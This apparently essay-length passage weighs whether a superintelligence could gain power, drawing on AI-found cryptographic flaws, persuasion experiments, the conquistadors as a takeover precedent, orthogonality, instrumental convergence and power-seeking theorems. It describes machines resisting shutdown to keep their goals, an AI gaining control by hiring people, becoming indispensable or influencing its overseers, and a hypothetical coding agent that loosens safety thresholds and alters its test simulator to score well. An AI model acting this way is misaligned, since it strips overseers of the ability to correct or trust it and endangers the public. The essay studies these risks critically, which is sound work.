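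So people still chose the target and steered the search. They also started after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and it is easier to look for a solution when you believe that one exists. The rumours concerned the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports Buckmaster's complaints about how OpenAI behaved. OpenAI denies having seen their work before its release.

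The software developer Simon Willison notes that the 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at public prices for GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million. That is a small sum for a famous theorem, but the search requires a data centre.

AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems besides Navier–Stokes within a few months, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026). One was the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous of all, which Alpöge proved in November working with Anthropic's internal models.

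Some of these results needed far less computing power. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines results on 372 open problems that OpenAI released on a single day in October, and puts the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. Of the 372 results, 63% were full solutions, and no group of human mathematicians has ever solved anything like that many open problems in so short a time. But OpenAI had set the model about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved about 6% of what it attempted.

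A theorem does not directly give anyone power. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He still expects mathematics to advance science and technology eventually, and he has no doubt that people who understood the new ideas would find practical uses for some of them. An ASI could look for those uses itself. However, the Navier–Stokes proof shows how far a theorem can be from a practical use. It shows where the equations stop describing real fluids, which cannot move infinitely fast, but it gives no one new control over water or air.

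Mathematics is also unusually convenient for a machine because a computer can check the answer. In most other sciences, checking an answer means running an experiment.

### Experiment

Medicine is a good example of the difference. On 9 September, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had given the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with generative AI. A Phase 3 trial is the large test that normally comes before approval. According to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (JRJ, 2026), this one will recruit 320 patients at 47 centres in China. Patients take either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors know which. The main measure is how quickly their lung capacity declines.

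A year of lung disease takes a year to observe, however intelligent the researcher. A better drug designer could choose more promising molecules, so that fewer trials fail, or find an early sign in the blood that predicts a patient's condition a year later. But someone would first have to check that sign against real patients. Simulation can replace experiments where scientists know the governing laws and have enough computing power, as in much of engineering. They cannot yet simulate a whole human body well enough to skip the trial.

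This seems to rule out ASI abolishing disease within weeks of its arrival, but it is weaker evidence that harm would be slow. Drug trials take years partly because doctors must protect their patients and regulators want proof that the benefits outweigh the side effects. Anyone who wanted to do harm would ignore both concerns. They would still have to test their invention, and a failure might expose them, but they could accept much less certainty than a regulator does.

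### Manufacture

A design has no effect until someone builds it, which takes materials, energy, machines and labour. An ASI would need all of these just to keep running, and in a conflict with humanity it would at first depend on its opponents to make its chips, supply its electricity and repair its data centres.

Molecular manufacturing would remove much of this dependence, because a factory that could make almost anything from common materials could make more factories. But someone would have to build the first one with existing tools. Nielsen's recipe avoids the problem differently, since by definition it would need only things that are easy to get. Both arguments assume that physics allows an easy way to make what is needed. Intelligence could discover such a way, but it could not create one that physics rules out.

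A more ordinary possibility is that people will build the factories and then automate them. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous writer theahura (2026) argues that physical work offers no lasting protection, because investors are putting large sums into robotics and developers can pay people to record themselves doing a task, then train AI on the recordings. If robots come to do most factory work, a machine that controlled them would need little human labor. But that would take a lot of construction, which people could see happening. Until then, ASI would have to get people to do the physical work, and persuading them would depend more on social skill than on science.

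### Use

The last step is harder to plan than the others because opponents react. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and disable its weapons before anyone could launch them, and succeed on the first attempt without a full rehearsal. Better physics might provide better sensors, but nobody can deduce from the laws of nature where a country has hidden its weapons.

Most of these difficulties do not arise in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. An attack on a cipher is itself mathematics, so an attacker can test it by running a program, reproduce it by copying a file, and deliver it to its targets over the internet.

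In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two such attacks, which researchers found using the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use.

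The HAWK attack takes less human help to check than the AES attack. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. Anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is harder to check because it only speeds up an attack. A formal proof can help, but human experts often have to confirm that the theorem states the intended claim.

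More serious discoveries followed. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, and they have not published their methods.

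Outsiders cannot easily judge how close these discoveries come to a working attack. The US National Security Agency called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). In a joint notice the same day, the agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. Even if the calmer assessment is right, AI helped find flaws in systems that a great many people rely on, without anyone first having to build a laboratory or a factory.

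Defenders can switch to "post-quantum" methods, which rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. But switching takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their systems several years from now and have brought that forward to the first half of 2027. They knew about the problem before almost anyone else, so many other organisations will probably take longer.

Having many attackers may be less of an advantage than it seems. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, modelled cyberattacks by agents that each try something different or learn from one another's results. He found that small increases in the number or quality of defences can offset very large increases in the number of attackers. Suppose, for example, that a system has three independent layers of defence and each stops 99% of attempts, so that one attempt in a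 million gets through. A fourth such layer reduces this to one in a hundred million, so the attacker needs a hundred times as many attempts to do as well as before.

The calculation depends on the layers failing independently. If all four rely on the same cipher, one mathematical discovery could defeat them all. A superior intellect might therefore pose more danger by finding a shared flaw than by launching a million separate attacks.

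### AI as "normal technology"

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best-known case that the outside world will set the pace. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society greatly but gradually. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and spreading those products through the economy, and they argue that each stage limits how fast change can happen. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, illustrates the stages with a new language model, a legal research tool that uses it, and the slow adoption of that tool by law firms. On this view, transformative effects will take decades.

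Narayanan and Kapoor also reject superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized". In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they split intelligence into "capability and power". Roughly, capability is how well a system performs tasks, and power is how much it can change in the world. This distinction bears directly on the second premise, which assumes that enough capability will produce power. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the system, such as the building permit that a bridge would still need however well a model designed it.

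History supports the view that AI's effects will come slowly. Narayanan points out in a set of slides that most knowledge work now goes through the internet, but that this shift took a few decades and had only small effects on productivity. The drug rentosertib fits the pattern, since AI sped up the search for the molecule but won't shorten the clinical trial.

The evidence from cryptography fits less well with the guide's argument that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives society many chances to intervene. The weaknesses were discovered while companies were testing unreleased models, and they led to a government warning before any customer could use those models. The speed limits also slow defence. If organisations take years to replace their encryption, they stay exposed throughout, however quickly the companies announce the problem.

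A more general reply is that studies of how technologies spread describe millions of people and firms each deciding whether to adopt a product, and a machine acting on its own discoveries would not need to wait for them. It would still need equipment and materials, so experiments and construction would slow it down. The length of the delay would depend on the kind of harm, and would probably be shortest for purely digital attacks.

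Critics also doubt that the historical pattern will hold once machines can do everything people do. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the opposing view, in which superintelligence would transform the world very soon after arriving, perhaps packing a century of technological progress into a decade. According to theahura, the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI will come to cover the full range of human abilities. That seems too simple, because people already have those abilities and still wait a year for the results of a year-long trial. A better reply is that many delays have human causes, such as slow decisions, scarce experts and poor coordination, and that machines could shorten these delays even if they could not speed up biology. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another response, suggests that the essay is popular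 mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but does not affect how fast factories can be built.

Narayanan has since made the claim more conditional. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he defended the framework as correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs. In a later note, he warned against assuming that more automated research means faster progress. Individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and has similar ideas. Mathematics has so far been an exception, at least if progress means solving famous problems.

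In the same note, Narayanan predicts that people will keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify, and that this human bottleneck will let them stay in control. He thinks a fully closed loop of self-improvement could end that control, and he proposes the loop as a target for regulation. Much of the protection he describes therefore depends on people staying in the process. Some delays would remain whatever people chose, because cells take time to grow and concrete takes time to set. But a company or an army can decide to stop waiting for human approval, and it will be tempted to if its rivals already have.

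## Social skill as a source of power

An ASI without a body could act through people, and with enough human help it would not need robots of its own. Bostrom's 1998 definition includes social skills but leaves open how much power superhuman social skill would bring.

### Six kinds of influence

People often use "persuasion" to mean any way of getting results with words. This covers at least six kinds of influence, which are worth separating because they require different things of a machine and fail in different ways.

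Informing means telling people true things and leaving them to draw conclusions, but it still gives power to whoever picks the facts. An AI that wrote a bank's market reports could redirect a lot of money without writing anything false. An AI can also influence people when nobody intends it to. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people talked aloud with a language model about the merits of feminism, and opinions moved in favour of feminism even when the model had no side to argue.

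Persuading means openly arguing for a belief or an action. Persuading enough voters can change who runs a government, and persuading a few officials can change what it does. Manipulating means exploiting a weakness in someone's judgement or hiding something they would want to know. A fraudster who imitates a chief executive to get a transfer from the accounts department needs to succeed only once, but people who discover they have been manipulated usually end the relationship.

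In bargaining, each side gives the other something it wants, so neither has to change the other's mind. *Levels of superpersuasion*, an online essay, suggests that much human persuasion is really this kind of exchange. Even a mediocre car salesman can offer a ride in a nice car, and an employer can offer money and status. A machine that owns nothing has less to offer, but one that is a superhuman scientist might soon make money by selling its discoveries.

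Hiring is a form of bargaining, and workers need not share their employer's goals or even know them. Paying people is therefore probably the most direct way for a machine to turn words into physical work. A machine with money could pay for building work, laboratory tests or security guards through ordinary contracts. It would need a bank account, or a person or company to hold one for it, which would give banks and the police a point at which to intervene.

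A system can also become indispensable, so that removing it would cost people more than giving in to it. If a government could no longer run its electricity grid or its army's supplies without an ASI, the machine could ask for a great deal. *Levels of superpersuasion* points out that an AI could gain this sort of power by running a company or a government very well, without being especially good at persuasion. (Whole institutions could also slide into dependence on AI with no machine seeking power at all.)

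Researchers have studied persuasion far more than the other five, partly because it is easy to test in an online survey.

### What the persuasion experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports the largest test so far, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The models argued for a set position, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points on average compared with a control group, after conversations of about nine minutes. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted it by 8.3 points. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

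Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. An earlier experiment had seemed to show a much larger effect. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate online for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, politics and similar details. With those details, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with a human opponent who didn't have them. Without them, its advantage was not statistically significant. The paper originally concluded that personalisation made the difference, but in *Author Correction* (2026) the same researchers fixed a calculation error and found that GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive with the details than without them (P = 0.07). In *Testing theories of political persuasion using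 AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. So a demographic profile doesn't seem to help much in changing someone's mind. None of these experiments tested the effect of months of private conversation, which would reveal far more about a person than a demographic form does.

Human persuaders may do badly in such studies because they have little reason to try. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders for success. The 1,242 participants either took a quiz, earning money for correct answers, or tried to steer a quiz taker towards a right or wrong answer. Quiz takers followed the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and human persuaders 59.9% of the time. The gap was wider when the persuader argued for a wrong answer,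 with quiz takers following Claude 45.7% of the time and humans 35.4%. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than people overall.

Those human persuaders were ordinary online workers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against much more skilled persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some then practised with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place.

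| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with a neutral chat (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's lead came from the amount it wrote. It sent 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly a debater's length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Among Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, this advantage corresponds to speed, and the experiment gives no sign of an advantage in quality.

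The same study also tested whether an AI could persuade people to give away money. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years competed with an AI to get people to donate some of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a machine acquiring resources by talking, though people give up a pound more readily than their savings.

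Getting people to act is a different skill from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A machine that needed human helpers might therefore do better to look for people who are already partly willing than to try to convert its opponents.

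### Durability and accuracy

Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 experiments on many models, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 contest with debaters and canvassers, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

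It matters less if persuasion wears off after the person has acted. A donor who later loses interest has still given the money, and a vote or signed contract stands even if the person changes their mind. A long project, such as building a factory, would need people who stayed persuaded or were paid to keep working.

Greater persuasiveness also came with some loss of accuracy. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were broadly accurate. For one of the most persuasive models, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was instructed to argue with information and 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system with every feature chosen for persuasiveness would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

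The falsehoods do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. More likely, models make more mistakes when they try to fit in more claims. But listeners are bad at spotting falsehoods. In the 2026 contest, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Deliberate deception also worked fairly well in the quiz experiment, where people who took the quiz alone got 70% of answers right and those Claude tried to mislead got 55%.

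### Persuasion in ordinary use

In all these studies, researchers paid people to sit through an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested arguments that arise during ordinary chatbot use. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other users had an ordinary chatbot throughout, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

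Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If people had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert argument would have shifted the vote by one percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21.

One reason is that the chatbot rarely had an opening to mention basic income. Four in ten of the targeted users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss economics. But rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because users with the most openings had more than twice as many relevant conversations as users with the fewest and were no more persuaded. The remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument.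 Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than an ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

This is good evidence against the fear that a company could sway a country by quietly changing a chatbot's instructions. It is weaker evidence about an ASI, which would not have to rely on passing remarks to thousands of people. Velez and colleagues also deliberately kept the instruction restrained and did not train the model to persuade.

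### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

*Levels of superpersuasion* ranks persuasive ability from "subhuman" up to complete control of behaviour, where the right sounds or words could make a person do anything they are physically capable of. One level is a machine as persuasive as history's most charismatic leaders that could address everyone individually, and the author would be surprised by anything beyond it. Even that comparison may overstate the power of persuasion, because such leaders depended heavily on their situation. Rasputin had great influence over the Russian royal couple because they believed he could heal their son, but other people at court, who did not need him, murdered him.

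Attention limits how much an AI can persuade people. Elections and voting made up about half a percent of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. People also have interests that talk does not easily change. A salesman can sell a car to someone who wants one, but *Levels of superpersuasion* calls selling one to somebody who doesn't "borderline impossible".

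Distrust helps people resist AI persuasion, though not reliably. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short warning before the conversation and found that it gave some protection. In the quiz experiment, Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question. After people had seen through one of Claude's wrong answers, they followed it 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. But people do not seem to discount a model because of where it comes from. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found that a model was equally persuasive whether it was described to participants as American or Chinese.

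Competing messages may cancel one another out, for instance if both sides in an election use equally persuasive AI, but this protects people only if the systems producing the messages are independent of each other. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that power could then pass to the companies that supply the systems, because those companies decide which positions a model will argue for.

The experiments give some support to a ceiling. Replacing an ordinary online worker with a world-class debater added less than four points. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points, so if that trend continued, gaining ten more points through size alone would take roughly two million times as much computing power. Writing more must also stop helping at some point, since a 294-word reply already takes most people over a minute to read. However, training methods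 made more difference than size. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably equally large differed by 3.5 points, more than the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Nobody knows what an ASI could achieve by training itself.

A limit on how persuasive AI is on average might not provide much safety. A commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* imagines a likeable AI, not necessarily a very clever one, that gets several talented people attached to it. If a system talked to a hundred million people and won the devotion of one in 100,000, it would have a thousand followers, and experiments that report averages would not detect them. But those followers would probably not be the people with money, high office or weapons, and a thousand people would struggle to keep a secret. The people who oversee AI systems can also be influenced.

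A machine with money, valuable discoveries or a position of trust could get a lot of help from people even if, as seems plausible, talk alone will never let it control them at will. It could still bargain with people or hire them, and most people need no clever argument to accept a good wage.

### The conquistadors as a precedent

Small forces have sometimes taken over large societies. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) discusses three cases from the early sixteenth century: Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He argues that fairly modest advantages in technology and strategy let them defeat much larger opponents. He adds that he is not a historian and that the cases don't prove anything about AI.

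Cortés set out with six hundred men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Pizarro's victory is closer to the worry about ASI because it depended so heavily on one person. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* describes how the emperor Atahualpa had some forty thousand soldiers nearby and felt he had little to fear. The Spaniards ambushed and captured him, collected an enormous ransom in gold, and executed him in 1533. They then allied with local peoples and took the city of Cuzco the same year.

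Disease complicates the comparison. Smallpox killed thousands in the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, in 1521, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* attributes the city's fall as much to the disease as to Spanish arms and strategy. The surviving Aztecs still vastly outnumbered the Spaniards, but an empire that has lost many of its soldiers and leaders may be unable to fight together. Smallpox doesn't explain the Portuguese victories, although seizing a port from the sea is easier than conquering an empire by land. Famous conquests are also a biased sample, because failed expeditions attract less attention.

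Cortés took Tenochtitlán with the help of native allies, who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. His victory supports the argument about social skill, because he gained much of his strength by making deals within a divided society. The example also bears on whether an ASI would have to be stronger than all of humanity. If people never acted together, it would only have to be stronger than those who opposed it.

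The conquistadors had guns, horses and ships, which a machine that can only talk lacks. Capturing a leader is also less useful than it was. If someone kidnapped an American president, the vice-president would take over and nobody would obey the kidnapper. An ASI would do better to leave the president in office and become a trusted adviser. That would be harder to notice, but the president would still have to get decisions past colleagues, courts and voters.

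After the conquest, Cortés was probably the wealthiest man in the New World, and his wealth and popularity led the Spanish crown to curtail his power, according to Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés*. The crown could do so because he still depended on Spain for his legal authority and for many of his men and supplies. An ASI that held power through human allies would have a similar weakness for as long as it needed them.

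## Why a superintelligence's goals might conflict with ours

The argument's third premise is that an ASI might not reliably want what people want. If it did, it could be very powerful without doing harm. The usual defence of the premise is that a very intelligent machine could have goals unlike people's, and that pursuing those goals could bring it into conflict with people.

### The orthogonality thesis

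The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the thesis after the perpendicular axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't limit its position on the other. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve any goal. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

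The standard illustration is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose a factory owner builds one. At first it does what the owner hoped, running the factory more efficiently and finding cheaper steel. But its goal has no limit, so it has no reason to stop when the owner has enough paperclips. It could make more by building more factories, mines and power stations. People occupy land and use energy that could go towards making paperclips, and they might switch the machine off. If it becomes powerful enough, the plan that produces the most paperclips may be one that leaves no people alive. The machine could know that the owner never wanted this, but that knowledge would not give it a reason to stop.

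Nobody expects this particular disaster, but the example is meant to counter the common assumption that an intelligent machine would also have the values people associate with wisdom, such as benevolence or scientific curiosity.

The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people go from this modest claim to the much stronger one that bad goals are likely, and so overstate the chance of hostile AI. This criticism is fair of some writers. How worried anyone should be depends on how developers actually give machines their goals.

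### Whether intelligence would bring morality

Immanuel Kant held that more rational beings have better moral insight and are more strongly motivated to act on it. David Hume thought that beliefs, including beliefs about what is good, cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Kant was right, an ASI might be safer than any human ruler.

Some anecdotal evidence supports Kant. In a blog post on his paper *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung recalls Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. But the Nazis were driving many scientists out of their posts, and the scientists all had human upbringings and emotions, which a machine might not have.

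Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object more carefully that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control refers to general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater and includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. The claim that intelligence can go with any goal refers to instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. Müller and Cannon accept each claim in its own sense, but they argue that combining them is invalid because the meaning of "intelligence" changes between the two.

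Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a chess computer. Existing chess programs are harmless partly because their calculations cover only the board. A dangerous one would have to work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it would play better with the world's electricity supply. They ask why a machine able to think that far outside the game would not also consider whether winning at chess is worth so much. An adult playing against a small child can see that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and may let the child win.

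Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine would need some standard for comparing goals. A paperclip maker considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would still have its old goal while deciding, so it would choose whichever option led to more paperclips. That would nearly always mean keeping the old goal. An unusual exception would be if a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip maker changed its goal.

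This account explains the line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary. The goal of winning at chess gives a machine a reason to think about its power supply, but no reason to give up chess. The reply works well for a machine that already has one fixed final goal, but it is less conclusive for a mind without one. People have many vague and conflicting goals, and they sometimes change what they care about after thinking about it. A language model may be more like people in this respect than like the paperclip maker, in which case reflection could make its goals better or worse.

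Häggström also admits that his reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligent machine can have a stable final goal. He names three claims that would together defeat the reply: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that knows them must act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), cites a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics, in which 65% accepted or leaned towards the view that objective moral truths exist, and 41% the view that moral judgement motivates action. If those opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. The true share is probably lower, since Dung thinks believers in objective moral truth are less likely than others to hold the second view.

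Dung argues that even the combination would not protect anyone. Philosophers who hold that a sincere moral judgement always motivates are making a claim about what counts as a sincere judgement. If a machine wrote excellent ethics papers and then killed everyone, they would conclude that it had never really judged killing to be wrong. The objection succeeds only if enough intelligence guarantees genuine moral judgement as well as mastery of moral theory, and nobody has shown that it does.

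Even a moral machine might not spare humanity. Häggström cites a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book about the possibility that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so a machine that followed this morality would have a strong reason to turn them, along with everything else, into something that produced more.

### Instrumental convergence

A machine could have strange goals and still leave people alone. One that cared only about calculating the digits of pi sounds like a good neighbour. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, and it is the main reason to doubt this. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the argument in 2008 under the name of "basic AI drives", by which he meant tendencies that an advanced system will have unless its designers counteract them. Bostrom lists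 five such means:

- self-preservation, because an agent that no longer exists usually cannot advance its goal
- keeping its goal unchanged, because a future self with another goal would not pursue the present one
- greater intelligence, because better decisions achieve more
- better technology, because it produces more from the same inputs
- resources, because nearly every project uses matter and energy

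The list is less reassuring when applied to the pi calculator. It could calculate more digits with more computers, and people would be using electricity and land it could use for them. Bostrom adds that such a machine might behave well while cooperation produced the most digits, then turn against people once it no longer needed them. If so, a weak machine's good behaviour would be poor evidence of how it would behave once it became more powerful.

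A modest goal does not necessarily solve the problem. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. It could recount them to be surer there were 32, then build better instruments and count again. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the machine would continue if it had nothing better to do and checking had no drawback. This depends heavily on the design, since a machine that stopped at 99.9% certainty, or that also had the goal of leaving people alone, would not behave like this. Bostrom also expects agents to expand less if they face equally powerful rivals or lack the technology to use new resources easily.

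### The objection that machines need no drives

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is among the best-known critics of this reasoning. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals evolved the urges to survive and to dominate because their ancestors had to compete, and that engineers can build an intelligent machine without these urges.

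The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Torres's *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (2017), makes a similar point: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." But this is almost the orthogonality thesis. If goals are separate from intelligence, a machine need not want either to dominate people or to protect them. Torres compares people to ants on a building site, which the builders kill without hatred.

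Self-preservation does not require an instinct either. Müller and Cannon quote Russell's remark that a machine "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". A robot whose only goal was to fetch coffee would therefore have a reason to avoid being switched off before it finished.

LeCun made a better argument in an online debate with Russell and others the same year. He argued that designers choose the objective, so they can add terms that forbid harm, and that they can correct their mistakes while the machines are still weak. He thought people would have to be extremely stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards. This is a strong reply to the paperclip story, in which the designer takes no precautions. It depends on designers being able to write down what they want, and on the machine learning the goal they wrote.

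### A theorem about power

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) examines mathematically how strongly agents tend to seek power. It defines an agent's power as, roughly, its average ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals.

Suppose a machine can either accept being switched off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal gives each of the ten outcomes a random value, the best outcome will be one of the nine in 90% of cases. The machine then does better by staying on because it has more outcomes to choose from, even though it places no value on survival itself.

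The theorem generalises this to environments where one choice leads to a larger set of possible futures than another, and the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. Any assignment of values to states of the world can be turned into others by shuffling the values among the states in the ways that the environment's symmetries allow. For most of the assignments produced this way, the best plan keeps the larger set of futures available.

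The theorem makes the demanding assumptions that the world has a finite number of states and that the agent knows how that world works and plans perfectly. It also gives every shuffled version of a goal equal weight, whereas developers do not choose goals at random. And an agent can keep its own options open without taking away anyone else's, so the argument needs another step to get from avoiding shutdown to seizing control.

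The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined that step in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), using decision theory to ask what agents with randomly selected desires would tend to do. He found that they would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving their desires, and towards having more choices later. He found no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. An agent with random desires is as likely to want a world in which it has few resources as one in which it has many. Gallow concluded that these biases support the prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best.

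This is a good objection to anyone who treats instrumental convergence as a law of nature. But random desires may be the wrong test for real machines. People want AI to cure diseases, write software and run companies, and money and computing power usually help with jobs like these. Useful goals could therefore produce more convergence than random ones. People also expect the machine to respect limits as it pursues these goals, and whether it does depends on what it learns in training.

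### Badly specified objectives

Training can give a machine the wrong goal even if everyone involved has good intentions, for instance by rewarding the wrong thing. Dung gives the example of game-playing systems that collected points without playing as intended, such as by moving in circles indefinitely. The designers wanted skilful play but rewarded points, so the systems became very good at getting points. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is harmless in a video game, and the designers can correct the scoring.

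*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a more serious hypothetical case. An electricity company rewards a coding agent for reducing the number of outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator, so both scores improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The company could forbid these two tricks once it knew about them, but a more capable agent would have many more, and nobody could list them all beforehand.

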